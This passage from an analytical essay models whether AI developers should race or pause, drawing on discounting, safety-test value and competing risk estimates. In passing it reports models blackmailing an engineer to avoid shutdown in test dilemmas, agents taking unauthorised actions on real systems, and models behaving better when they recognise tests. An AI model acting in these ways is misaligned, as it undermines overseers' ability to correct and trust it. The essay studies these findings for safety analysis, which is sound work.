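A developer might care about all generations, expect humanity to last another million years, and think success would make life twice as good for the next 40 years and no better afterwards. Without discounting, catastrophe is 25,000 times as bad as success is good, so the developer would prefer a permanent stop at almost any risk of catastrophe. At a 3 percent discount rate, the ratio falls to about 1.4 and the break-even risk rises to 41 percent. Waiting ten years reduces the value of going ahead by 26 percent at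 this rate, but by almost nothing without discounting.

But discounting also shrinks the gain from very long lives, because most of the extra years are centuries away. At a 3 percent rate, a 1,400-year life expectancy is worth about 33 present years and a 40-year one is worth 18. Success no longer multiplies the value of a life by 35. It doesn't even double it. The effect on the highest acceptable risk in the go/no-go model is large:

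| Discount rate | Value of 40 years | Value of 1,400 years | Acceptable risk | If life is twice as good after success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 1,400 | 97% | 99% |
| 3% | 18.2 | 32.6 | 44% | 72% |
| 10% | 8.0 | 9.9 | 19% | 60% |

Discounting has much less effect on the last column because a better life begins as soon as AI succeeds. Greater impatience makes a developer more cautious if it hopes mainly for centuries of extra life, but hardly affects its caution if it hopes mainly for a quick improvement in ordinary life.

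Bostrom observes that a large improvement in the quality of life can reverse the effect of discounting on how long a temporary wait should last. For a 50 percent risk that falls by 10 percent a year, discounting lengthens the best wait if success brings only longer life, from 9.4 years without discounting to 11.3 years at a 3 percent rate and 12.5 years at 5 percent. If success also makes life twice as good, a higher discount rate shortens the best wait, from 7.7 years at 1.5 percent to 6.7 at 3 percent and 5.7 at 5 percent.

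Under his formula, discounting favours an earlier launch when the proportional improvement in the quality of life exceeds the fall in the yearly death rate divided by g, the rate at which safety work reduces the risk, and a later launch when it does not. Success lowers the yearly death rate by about 2.4 percentage points. If safety work cuts the risk by 10 percent a year, discounting therefore favours an earlier launch once success makes life more than about 23 percent better. If safety work cuts the risk by 1 percent a year, life would have to be more than about 3.4 times as good. Whether an impatient developer leans towards racing therefore depends on what it hopes to gain and how quickly it expects safety to improve.

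### Short pauses and late pauses

A developer can sincerely support a short pause and oppose a long one because the losses from waiting continue while safety work removes fewer percentage points of risk each year. Suppose the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by 10 percent a year, and the discount rate is 3 percent. If an immediate safe success is worth 1 and a permanent stop is worth 0, racing is worth 0.55. Waiting for the best length of time, 2.6 years, is worth 0.57, and waiting ten years is worth only 0.49. Any wait of less than about six years is better than racing, but only slightly.

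The timing of a pause matters as well as its length. Bostrom expects safety progress to be rapid just after the system is completed and to slow once researchers have solved the easier problems. In one of his schedules, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 percent a year for the next year, 5 percent a year for the next five years, and 2 percent a year after that. A 20 percent risk would fall to 14 percent in the first 3.6 months and to 10.5 percent a year later. Five more years would lower it only to about 8 percent.

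With a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good after success, the test favors waiting longer only if the risk is at least about 3 percent in the first stage, 12 percent in the second and 37 percent in the third. Almost any developer would want to wait through the first few months, but few would want to continue into the slow years. Bostrom's own calculation, which includes mild risk aversion, gives an optimal pause of 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5 percent and 1.3 years if it is 20 or 50 percent.

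In the same model, the best plan can be to race until the pause begins. Suppose developers would normally need five years to build the system, and the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by only 5 percent a year while they build it. If they could build it immediately, the best plan in Bostrom's model would be to do so, pause for 1.3 years and then launch, 3.7 years earlier than otherwise. A developer could therefore want everyone to race now and pause later. But this assumes that racing doesn't make the system more dangerous, and that developers who have just raced for years will manage to stop.

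Gan reaches nearly the opposite conclusion about timing. His model covers an 18-month period that begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at almost every intellectual task. The danger comes partly from building stronger systems and partly from operating the current one, and a pause stops only the danger from building. In Bostrom's timing models, AI causes a catastrophe only at launch, so a developer can study a finished system without risk before launching it.

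Gan finds that a 12-month pause works best at the very beginning if safety research stays equally productive, because everything researchers learn then protects all later systems. If developers also move computing power from capabilities research to safety research, such a pause cuts the risk of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. At the usual level of safety effort, a pause that starts after about month 16 increases the risk, because the current system is already dangerous and pausing further development can prevent little additional danger.

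In Gan's model, a later pause can leave less risk than an immediate one if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period and half of what researchers learn at the beginning becomes useless by the end. The best pause then starts in month 9 and leaves a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. The model's initial risk of 75 percent is far above most company heads' estimates, but Gan notes that the best time to start doesn't depend on it. The case for pausing just before deployment is strongest when developers can safely contain the system they are studying. If they can't, an earlier pause is better, even if the research is somewhat less productive.

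### What safety tests add

Even if a pause makes a system no safer, it can give a developer time to test whether the system is safe enough to use. Suppose a developer puts the risk at 20 percent because it thinks the true figure is equally likely to be 0 or 40 percent. If k is 3, racing is worth 1 − 0.2 × 4 = 0.2. If the developer instead pauses for a test that reveals the true figure, it goes ahead when the risk is zero and gets 1 before discounting. When the risk is 40 percent, going ahead would be worth −0.6, so it stops and gets 0. Before the test, the pause is therefore worth 0.5 × d, which is better than racing if d, the share of the value of success left after the wait, is more than 0.4.

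The test is useful only because its result can change the decision. If k were 1, going ahead would be worth 0.2 even at a 40 percent risk. The developer would launch regardless of the result, so the pause would waste time.

Bostrom models less reliable tests. When the system is ready, its true risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. Developers run a new test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails each test with a probability equal to its current risk. Without safety progress, a single pass would lower the average estimate from 50 to about 20 percent, and a single failure would raise it to about 80 percent. Repeated tests would identify a very dangerous system fairly reliably but would hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk, and many real disagreements lie in that range.

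Tests can lengthen or shorten the pause. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, they increase the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9 to 20.6 percent. In another, they shorten the average wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years while the average risk rises from 15.4 to 16.9 percent, because developers no longer hold back systems that are probably safe. The overall benefit is at most 3.6 percent across his eight scenarios. Bostrom attributes this small benefit partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He stresses that tests are valuable only if those in charge are willing and able to act on the results. A developer that expects pressure to launch despite a failed test should therefore place little value on testing during a pause.

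### The time preferences of real developers

There is little direct evidence of the discount rates AI developers apply to these decisions, and their leaders' statements about urgency are a poor substitute. Häggström quotes the end of an essay by Amodei, "We have no time to lose", as a sign that Amodei wants to press ahead. But the line follows a call for courage in the face of danger, so it could equally mean that people should hurry to prepare. Gan reports that Amodei has since argued that slower progress could allow a year or two for safety research and testing. This suggests that he would accept some delay, but it doesn't show what discount rate he would use to value it.

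A company's investors may be less patient than its leaders. In the earlier example, the company's value would grow tenfold in a safe race, so k is 0.11. If its investors expect a return of about 15 percent a year, h is 0.15. If the risk fell by 10 percent a year during a pause, the company would want to pause only if the risk were above 53 percent. Even if safety work halved the risk every year, the threshold would be 16 percent. If a pause also gave the company a 10 percent chance each year of running out of money, h would be about 0.25 and the two thresholds would rise to 63 and 24 percent. These rates are invented, but they show how a company that considered only its own value could oppose a pause that its leaders wanted for their own sake.

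The cost of a pause includes salaries, debts and rent for data centres, but not customers lost to a rival, because under mutual restraint the rival waits too. How much these costs matter depends on what the company may do during the pause. In Gan's scenario, the pause that is easiest to finance does the least to reduce the risk. The company normally uses 50 percent of its computing power for research on capabilities, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. If it used all of it for customers during a pause, they would receive more than twice as much computing power, and in Gan's formula the value of the service would immediately rise by about half. This might help the company's finances for a time, but safety knowledge would grow at only half its usual speed. If the company instead moved the capabilities share into safety research, safety knowledge would grow more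 than twice as fast as usual, but customers would get no extra computing power.

The loss from delay also depends on how far ahead a company looks. In the most demanding plan that Gan examines in detail, the company spends a year on safety research alone, then resumes development while still devoting all its spare computing power to safety. Customers receive nothing for 30 months. Over five years, the company loses only 13 percent of the value of its services, because most of that value comes after the most capable systems arrive. Over two years, it loses all the value. A company with secure funding for five years could regard the plan as a moderate expense, while one that has to raise money within two years might not survive it.

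## Adjusting for a developer's trust in its own safety work

A developer may trust its own safety work in two ways, which change different parts of the inequality. It may believe that safety research keeps up even at racing speed, which would make the racing risk q close to the restraint risk r. Or it may believe that its own project is safer than its rival's, which would make q depend on who wins.

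### Safety work that keeps up with the race

If r equals q, the condition for preferring restraint becomes q(1 − d) > (1 − d)/(1 + k). As long as waiting loses some value, 1 − d is positive and cancels, leaving q > 1/(1 + k), the same test as for a permanent stop. A pause that doesn't reduce the danger only delays the gamble, so it helps only if the gamble is worse than the status quo.

Even a weaker form of this belief matters. In the earlier example with q at 20 percent and k at 3, a pause that halved the risk was worth up to two thirds of the value of going ahead. If the pause cut the risk only to 19 percent, it would be worth no more than about 17 percent of that value.

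Two rivals can both hold this belief and both be right, because it concerns how safety research works, not who does it better. Dario Amodei does not seem to hold it now, since he writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. Studying them to learn about the dangers of later systems would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. On his view, a pause would have left r close to q in 2023 but could bring r well below q today.

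### A risk that depends on who wins

Suppose a developer puts the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent if it wins the race and 25 percent if its rival wins, and its own chance of winning at 70 percent. Its racing risk is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 25% = 11%.

Now suppose a pause would cut both risks by a fifth, to 4 and 20 percent, but would let the rival draw level. Each developer then has an even chance of winning, and the restraint risk is

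0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 20% = 12%.

This developer thinks a mutual pause is more dangerous than racing, even though the pause makes both projects safer, because it gives the less safe project a better chance of winning. It would reject such a pause even if the delay itself had no downside. It might prefer a permanent stop, in which nobody wins, but only if it thought catastrophe was more than about 8 times as bad as success is good.

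The result depends on how much safer the pause makes both projects and how much of its lead the developer keeps. The table gives the risk under restraint for other assumptions, and the pause lowers the risk wherever that figure is below 11 percent.

| Cut in both risks | Developer keeps its 70% chance | Chance falls to 60% | Chance falls to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 13% | 15% |
| 20% | 8.8% | 10.4% | 12% |
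| 40% | 6.6% | 7.8% | 9% |
| 60% | 4.4% | 5.2% | 6% |

If the rival catches up, the pause has to cut both risks by more than about 27 percent to be worthwhile. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause cuts them by about 60 percent, which would be more than enough. If the cut is only 20 percent, the pause is worthwhile only if the developer keeps at least a 56 percent chance of winning.

A developer with these beliefs should therefore care a great deal about the terms of an agreement. An agreement that slows all developers proportionally may keep them in the same order, while a fixed ceiling on capabilities lets those behind catch up with whoever reaches it first. Amodei argues that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead. If he is right, the first column of the table applies, and a pause that cuts both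 risks by a fifth lowers the total from 11 to 8.8 percent.

### When both rivals think they are the safer one

The rival may reason the same way, with 5 percent for its own project, 25 percent for the other and a 70 percent chance of winning. Both developers then estimate 11 percent for racing and 12 percent for the pause, so both refuse to pause.

The two developers cannot both be right. Their estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 140 percent. Each expects the pause to lower its chance by 20 percentage points, although they cannot both lose the lead by pausing. Each also thinks the other's project is five times as dangerous as its own.

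An outsider who gave both developers equal credence would average their figures and put the risk at 15 percent for each project. Racing would then carry a 15 percent risk whoever won, compared with 12 percent for the pause. The outsider would therefore recommend the pause that both developers reject, using only the developers' own estimates.

None of this shows which developer is mistaken. If one of them really is safer and ahead, its figures are correct and it has good reason to refuse to pause. But it has little room for error, because the pause becomes as good as racing if its chance of winning is 65 percent instead of 70, or if the risk from its own project is 8.3 percent instead of 5.

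Errors of that size would not be surprising. Häggström warns that Amodei's high intelligence does not protect him from motivated reasoning. He objects in particular to Amodei's claim that people who don't build AI systems every day are wildly miscalibrated about how often neat theoretical stories turn out wrong. Häggström replies that if laboratory work has given Amodei grounds for optimism about superintelligence, Amodei should set out the reasoning. That request seems fair. Daily work with AI systems does provide evidence, but it concerns systems weaker than the ones in dispute, and the people who do it also have the most to gain from a reassuring answer.

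Competition can also select for optimism when nobody is biased. Suppose the true risk of a project is 20 percent, and five teams independently make honest, unbiased estimates, each equally likely to be 5, 20 or 35 percent. If teams that estimate 5 percent go ahead and the others hold back, there is an 87 percent chance that at least one team will go ahead, sincerely reporting a quarter of the true risk. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this the unilateralist's curse in 2016. A developer that goes ahead where others would have held back should raise its estimate for that reason alone, unless it knows something that they don't.

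Something similar may happen inside companies. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. If the staff who trust a company least are the most likely to leave, average trust among those who stay rises even though nobody has changed their mind.

### The case for safety-minded developers at the frontier

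Amodei (2026) gives the fullest defence of trusting a careful developer in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster, writing that the risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it". Whether someone can use a model to make a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards. The risk of humans losing control of a model depends on how carefully the developer trains it, how well the developer can see what is happening inside it, and whether the developer will hold it back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it is not absurd to put the risk of catastrophe at 5 percent for a careful developer and 25 percent for a careless one.

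Amodei's strategy for Anthropic, which he calls the Race to the Top, relies on influencing rivals. A company that builds carefully and still succeeds commercially can publish its safety techniques for others to adopt, and its good practices attract staff whom rivals also want. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. He says that after a few of these messages, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He also says the strategy does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI.

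It does give Anthropic a reason to stay near the front. In an October 2026 reply to the critic Nathan Calvin, reproduced in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei says these forces are "hugely more effective" for a company at the frontier. He lists steps that Anthropic took at a cost to its business, such as strict biological safeguards and support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular. One of Calvin's complaints is about Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", which is closer to the belief that safety requires one's own project to win.

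Suppose, in the numerical example, that the Race to the Top works and Anthropic's influence lowers the rival's risk from 25 to 15 percent. The racing risk would fall to 8 percent. The restraint risk, which assumes the rival catches up, would also be 8 percent. Any further improvement by the rival would make the pause safer than racing. So as a careful developer makes its rivals safer, it has less reason to fear a pause that lets them catch up.

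The argument also concerns whether one company should join a race, while the inequality compares everyone racing with everyone holding back. A careful company that joins a race among careless ones may well lower the risk, from 25 to 11 percent in the example, but everyone might still be safer if all of them held back. Even the benefit of joining is uncertain because a leading company also speeds up the field, as Amodei acknowledges. If the extra speed doubled the risk from both projects, the total would be 22 percent, only slightly below the original 25. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2026), argues that a company which builds superintelligence because it can do so more safely than others has an even greater duty to change the circumstances that force the choice. He has no confident answer on whether such a company should build it at all.

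A developer that gives a low catastrophe estimate for its own project often also assumes it will have a lead to use for safety work. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) interprets Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it can control and then using up its lead on alignment research. CA23 grants that Anthropic's models misbehave less in ordinary ways than OpenAI's and that the company has probably improved some of its competitors' practices, but predicts a lead of less than a month. A developer whose 5 percent estimate assumes a lead long enough for half a year of unhurried work should raise that estimate if it expects to have only a few weeks.

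### What the safety results support

Anthropic does have results to point to. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studies how earlier versions of Claude, the company's family of AI models, sometimes took drastic steps in fictional dilemmas, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the AI in the examples also explained its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 percent, and to about 1 percent with more examples.

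They then tried conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives thoughtful advice. These worked as well as the largest set of examples with one twenty-eighth of the text, although they looked nothing like the test. A developer can't train a powerful system on every situation it will meet, so it needs good behaviour to carry over to new ones. In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Its blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent.

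In the same work, training on cases like the test improved the test score but not behaviour on separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained this way, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than later models did. A developer that looked only at the test would have trusted the model too much. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values, depending on what they read beforehand about their intended behaviour. Developers can use this earlier reading to shape a model, but good examples alone do not determine what the model learns from them.

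By December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, was describing the overall record less hopefully. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, which show that some methods carry over better than others, but it suggests that a developer should not assume its methods will carry over to much more capable systems.

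Lindsey also explains why the team no longer prioritises a complete account of how models work. Such an account has proved difficult, while tools that translate a model's internal activity into text already support some of Anthropic's monitoring. The team does not yet consider those tools reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The older method, reading a model's written reasoning, is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing its reasoning down.

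Outside reviewers have reached a similar view of the company's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report*, published in August 2026, argues that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Their review was light and based only on the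 company's internal version of the report.

The reason for the low risk matters because q concerns much more capable systems. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a model is badly misaligned, a 5 percent chance that such a model could cause a catastrophe if nothing stopped it, and a 50 percent chance that the safeguards would fail. The risk is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5 percent. If a later model were certain to be capable of causing a catastrophe, and the other two probabilities stayed the same, the risk would be 10 percent. A developer that took the 0.5 percent as proof of its skill at alignment would badly underestimate the risk from the later model.

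A company's record of accidents is not a much better guide. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards during tests, took unauthorised actions on real computer systems. The company blames a failure of operational security and two alignment problems in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. OpenAI had a worse incident, in which hundreds of its agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, but Benton thinks Anthropic avoided one as severe partly by luck. If two equally careful companies each had an even chance of such an accident, exactly one of them would have it half the time, and the other would look safer than it was.

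### Evidence that would justify a lower figure

Evidence supports a low risk estimate for a developer's own project only if that evidence would probably have looked different had the project been dangerous. Suppose the project's risk of catastrophe is equally likely to be 5 percent (safe) or 25 percent (dangerous), an average of 15 percent. A safe project would pass a certain audit 90 percent of the time. If a dangerous one would pass 30 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate to 10 percent. If a dangerous one would pass 80 percent of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to about 14 percent.

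Outside audits are more convincing than a company's own because the auditor has less to gain from a pass. Preparing for one can also reveal problems the company missed. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts for unauthorised access and found three incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff assembling transcripts for METR then came across a set the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. A wider search of some 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity.

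The independence of such auditors is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Secrecy is another obstacle. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that it could help other developers. A rival reading the report has to take METR's word for much of it.

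METR has still disagreed with Anthropic in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers a February 2026 report, concludes that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim of very low risk. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, accepts that the risk was low but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

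To show that one company is safer than its rival, someone has to examine both by the same method; even a flawless audit of one is not enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is a start, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. If such a comparison showed a large gap, a developer would have much better grounds than its own impressions for figures as far apart as 5 and 25 percent.

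A published safety case, a structured argument from evidence to the conclusion that a system is safe enough, lets outsiders find the weak steps. Anthropic's risk report has roughly this form. It rates hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment as very unlikely, but its safeguards as only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment exists, so the argument depends heavily on the misalignment being absent. The report also concedes that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. METR (2026) had made this its main disagreement in a March review of an earlier report on Claude Opus 4.6, because a model that knows it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

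Developers can also make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method that simulates a model's use to predict how it will behave after release. *The Perilous State of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the predicted rates were quite accurate, typically off by a factor of 1.5, but that the method could not predict behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. In a service that handled a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur about 5,000 times a day, and a single occurrence might be enough to cause a catastrophe.

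Anthropic sets dated goals and states its confidence in meeting some of them. In February 2026 it had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could build an internal method for finding holes in its chemical and biological safeguards that matched the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that it met the goal in October. Because the company could have missed the goal, meeting it is some evidence that its confidence was justified. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal concerns misuse, not loss of control. A forecast would bear more directly on the 5 percent figure if a developer published it before training a more capable model, predicted how often the model would break rules in seemingly unmonitored situations, and had outsiders measure the result.

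## Three developers worked through at 10, 15 and 25 percent

Suppose restraint leaves a share s of the racing risk in place, so that r = s × q. Putting this into the inequality and solving for q gives the threshold

(1 − d) / [(1 + k)(1 − d × s)].

Three invented developers show how far apart thresholds can be.

- The future-focused developer gives great weight to later generations and thinks catastrophe is 9 times as bad as success is good. A pause would reduce the value of going ahead by a tenth and halve the risk.
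- The present-focused developer mainly wants benefits for people now alive, and its k is 0.4. A pause would also halve the risk, but it would reduce the value of going ahead by a quarter.
- The confident developer has a k of 1 and would lose 14 percent of the value by waiting. It trusts its safety work even at racing speed, so it expects a pause to remove only a tenth of the risk.

The last three columns show which option the developer prefers and by what margin, assuming each estimate is the risk of catastrophe from racing. The margin is measured on a scale where immediate success is worth 1 and the present course is worth 0.

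| Developer | k | d | s | Threshold | 10% | 15% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future-focused | 9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 2% | Restraint, 0.45 | Restraint, 0.73 | Restraint, 1.50 |
| Present-focused | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 29% | Racing, 0.16 | Racing, 0.12 | Racing, 0.03 |
| Confident | 1 | 0.86 | 0.9 | 31% | Racing, 0.09 | Racing, 0.07 | Racing, 0.03 |
| Confident, if a pause halves the risk | 1 | 0.86 | 0.5 | 12% | Racing, 0.03 | Restraint, 0.03 | Restraint, 0.15 |

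At 25 percent, racing is worth 1 − 0.25 × 1.4 = 0.65 to the present-focused developer. A pause is worth 0.75 × (1 − 0.125 × 1.4), or about 0.62, so the developer narrowly prefers that everyone race.

If the future-focused developer started from 25 percent, it would still hold back after the pause, because the remaining risk of 12.5 percent would exceed its break-even risk of 10 percent. Restraint is then worth 0 to it, while racing is worth −1.5.

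The confident developer is the easiest to persuade, because its preference depends on a factual belief about how much a pause helps safety research. If evidence convinced it that a pause halves the risk, its threshold would fall from 31 to 12 percent, and it would switch to restraint at 15 and 25 percent. The present-focused developer already thinks a pause halves the risk. At 10 or 15 percent, it would prefer racing even if a pause removed all the risk, because losing a quarter of the value is worse for it than running the full risk.

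### Which input matters most

The next table changes one input at a time across the range found among the three developers, and leaves each developer's other inputs alone.

| Developer | Threshold as k goes from 9 to 0.4 | As d goes from 0.9 to 0.75 | As s goes from 0.5 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future-focused | 2% to 13% | 2% to 4% | 2% to 5% |
| Present-focused | 4% to 29% | 13% to 29% | 29% to 55% |
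| Confident | 6% to 44% | 26% to 38% | 12% to 31% |

Over these ranges, the loss-to-gain ratio k changes the threshold most, by a factor of about 7 for every developer, compared with 2 to 3 for s and 1.5 to 2 for d. Catastrophe estimates of 10 and 25 percent differ by a factor of 2.5, so a disagreement about values can easily outweigh that difference.

Only a change in k could reverse the future-focused developer's preference. At a 10 percent risk, this developer would want everyone to race only if its k fell below about 0.8. With k unchanged, it would prefer the pause no matter how much value the pause destroyed, because racing at that risk is worth nothing to it.

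A low k can raise the threshold only so far. If success were infinitely good compared with the loss in a catastrophe, k would be zero, and the present-focused developer's threshold would still be only 40 percent. Bostrom's timing models have a similar limit: if life after success is 1,000 or 10,000 times better, the best waiting time is little different from that for a more modest improvement. Once success is that valuable, the main aim is to reach it, so some delay can be worthwhile if it makes success more likely.

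Wider ranges would change the ranking of inputs, because the threshold falls towards zero as d approaches 1. But a shorter pause, which raises d, also gives researchers less time to reduce the risk, so s usually rises too. If the confident developer's pause lost 1 percent of the value and still removed 10 percent of the risk, the developer's threshold would be about 5 percent. If the pause removed only 2 percent of the risk, the threshold would be 17 percent.

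Fudenberg and Koh provide a version for firms that care only about profit. Suppose two equally capable firms are exactly as far advanced as safety allows. Racing makes their profits grow faster than keeping pace with safety does, but it exposes both to a disaster that would end all profits. Both do better by keeping pace if racing carries a constant yearly risk greater than the yearly growth they give up. If profits would grow by 20 percent a year in a race and 10 percent otherwise, the threshold is about 10 percent a year, which adds up to a 63 percent chance of disaster within ten years. Faster safety progress favours restraint here because firms can then advance safely at almost racing speed. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety improves nearly that fast, because each firm may still race if it expects the other to.

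### Uncertainty about the estimate

Few people are sure of their own catastrophe estimate, but this uncertainty doesn't affect an expected-value comparison as long as the average estimate stays the same. Suppose the confident developer thinks the racing risk is equally likely to be 5 or 45 percent. Racing is worth 0.9 if the risk is 5 percent and 0.1 if it is 45 percent, so its average value is 0.5. A known risk of 25 percent gives the same value, because each extra percentage point of risk lowers the value of racing by the same amount.

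The average restraint risk matters in the same way, but averaging s gives the wrong answer. Suppose a pause would remove nine tenths of a 5 percent risk but only one tenth of a 45 percent risk, perhaps because extra research helps less with a harder problem. The average risk then falls from 25 to 20.5 percent, so the correct s is 0.82. Averaging the two values of s gives 0.5, which would wrongly imply that a pause halves the risk. Using 0.82 instead of 0.5 raises the confident developer's threshold from 12 to 24 percent.

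The average also has to be the ordinary mean. Bates, in *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, warns that means are misleading when estimates span several orders of magnitude. His best estimate of the risk from out-of-control AI is about 1.6 percent, and he emphasises that the true risk is more likely than not below 3 percent. That may describe the uncertainty well, but a developer choosing whether to race also has to count the less likely worlds in which the risk is high. If the risk is equally likely to be 1 or 25 percent, the ordinary mean is 13 percent and the geometric mean, the square root of the product, is 5 percent. A threshold of 12 percent falls between them, so the developer's choice depends on which mean it uses, and only the ordinary mean is the correct expected value.

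Many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. *Uncertainty Aversion with Second-Order Utilities and Probabilities* explains that standard expected utility theory does not distinguish the two bets, although there is ample evidence that people do. A developer who dislikes unknown odds would lean away from whichever option had the vaguer risk. That option may not be racing, since nobody has tried a worldwide pause on AI either.

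CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, raises the more basic objection that AI risk involves more ignorance than randomness, and that a probability is not always the best way to represent it. If only three sides of a die are visible and one of them has a star, the chance of rolling a star could be between 1/6 and 4/6, depending on the hidden sides. Similarly, a developer might say only that its racing risk is between 5 and 35 percent. That is enough for the future-focused developer, because the whole range is above its threshold. The other two developers have thresholds inside the range, so they would have to narrow it or adopt some rule for choosing without a probability.

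Greater uncertainty about q makes a pause more valuable if a developer can learn more before it decides, as with the safety tests discussed earlier.

### When developers disagree

Mutual restraint can happen only if every developer able to break it prefers it to mutual racing, so the average of their estimates or thresholds doesn't determine whether it's possible. If all three invented developers put the racing risk at 25 percent, restraint is much better for the future-focused developer and only slightly worse for the other two, who would still refuse it.

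The present-focused and confident developers are so close to indifference that better terms might persuade them to pause. The present-focused developer would accept a pause that halved the risk if it lost 20 percent of the value instead of 25. The confident developer would accept one that removed a tenth of the risk if it lost 8 percent instead of 14. At a racing risk of 10 percent, such a bargain would be much harder to design, because the losses would have to fall below about 7.5 and 2.5 percent, respectively.

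Developers with the same values and estimates can still disagree about racing if one is more likely to win. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* notes that, at a low enough risk, the game can be a deadlock for the favourite but not for its rival. Suppose winning is worth 1, losing −1 and catastrophe −9, and the favourite has a 70 percent chance of winning. The favourite prefers mutual racing to nobody building if the risk is below about 4 percent, while its rival prefers nobody building at any level of risk.

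Being behind can also make a developer more likely to break a pause. Roussel and colleagues, who model the players as states, include a case they call subversion. Suppose their σ is again 0.1, the loser gets nothing, catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, and the leading state would win 88 percent of the time if both paused. By racing alone, the weaker state could raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent. Its expected payoff would rise from 0.12 to 0.21, even allowing for the 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it won. The leader would still rather pause, since joining the race would lower its payoff from 0.51 to 0.45. Both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race, but the weaker one would break the pause.

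A developer may be able to break an agreement without anyone noticing. In an extension of Fudenberg and Koh's model, rivals see a firm's progress only when it deploys a system. A longer lag before deployment lets a firm build a larger lead in secret, which makes restraint harder to sustain.

Honest mistakes add to the problem. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) points out that the unilateralist's curse also works in reverse. When everyone has to take part in a pause, the developer that most underestimates its value can make it fail.

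Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose that each person require a larger expected benefit before acting alone. If the values of possible actions vary as much as the errors in people's estimates do, two people should each act only on an estimate above 0.54 standard deviations, and four people only on estimates above 1. A critical reply, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that the three concede that history does not clearly support such deference. The case for deference seems stronger here than for most innovations, since nobody could correct the mistake after an extinction. But deference can only reduce disagreements that come from errors about q, r or d, and the present-focused developer would still have a different k after correcting every factual mistake.

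### How the most reckless player sets the limit

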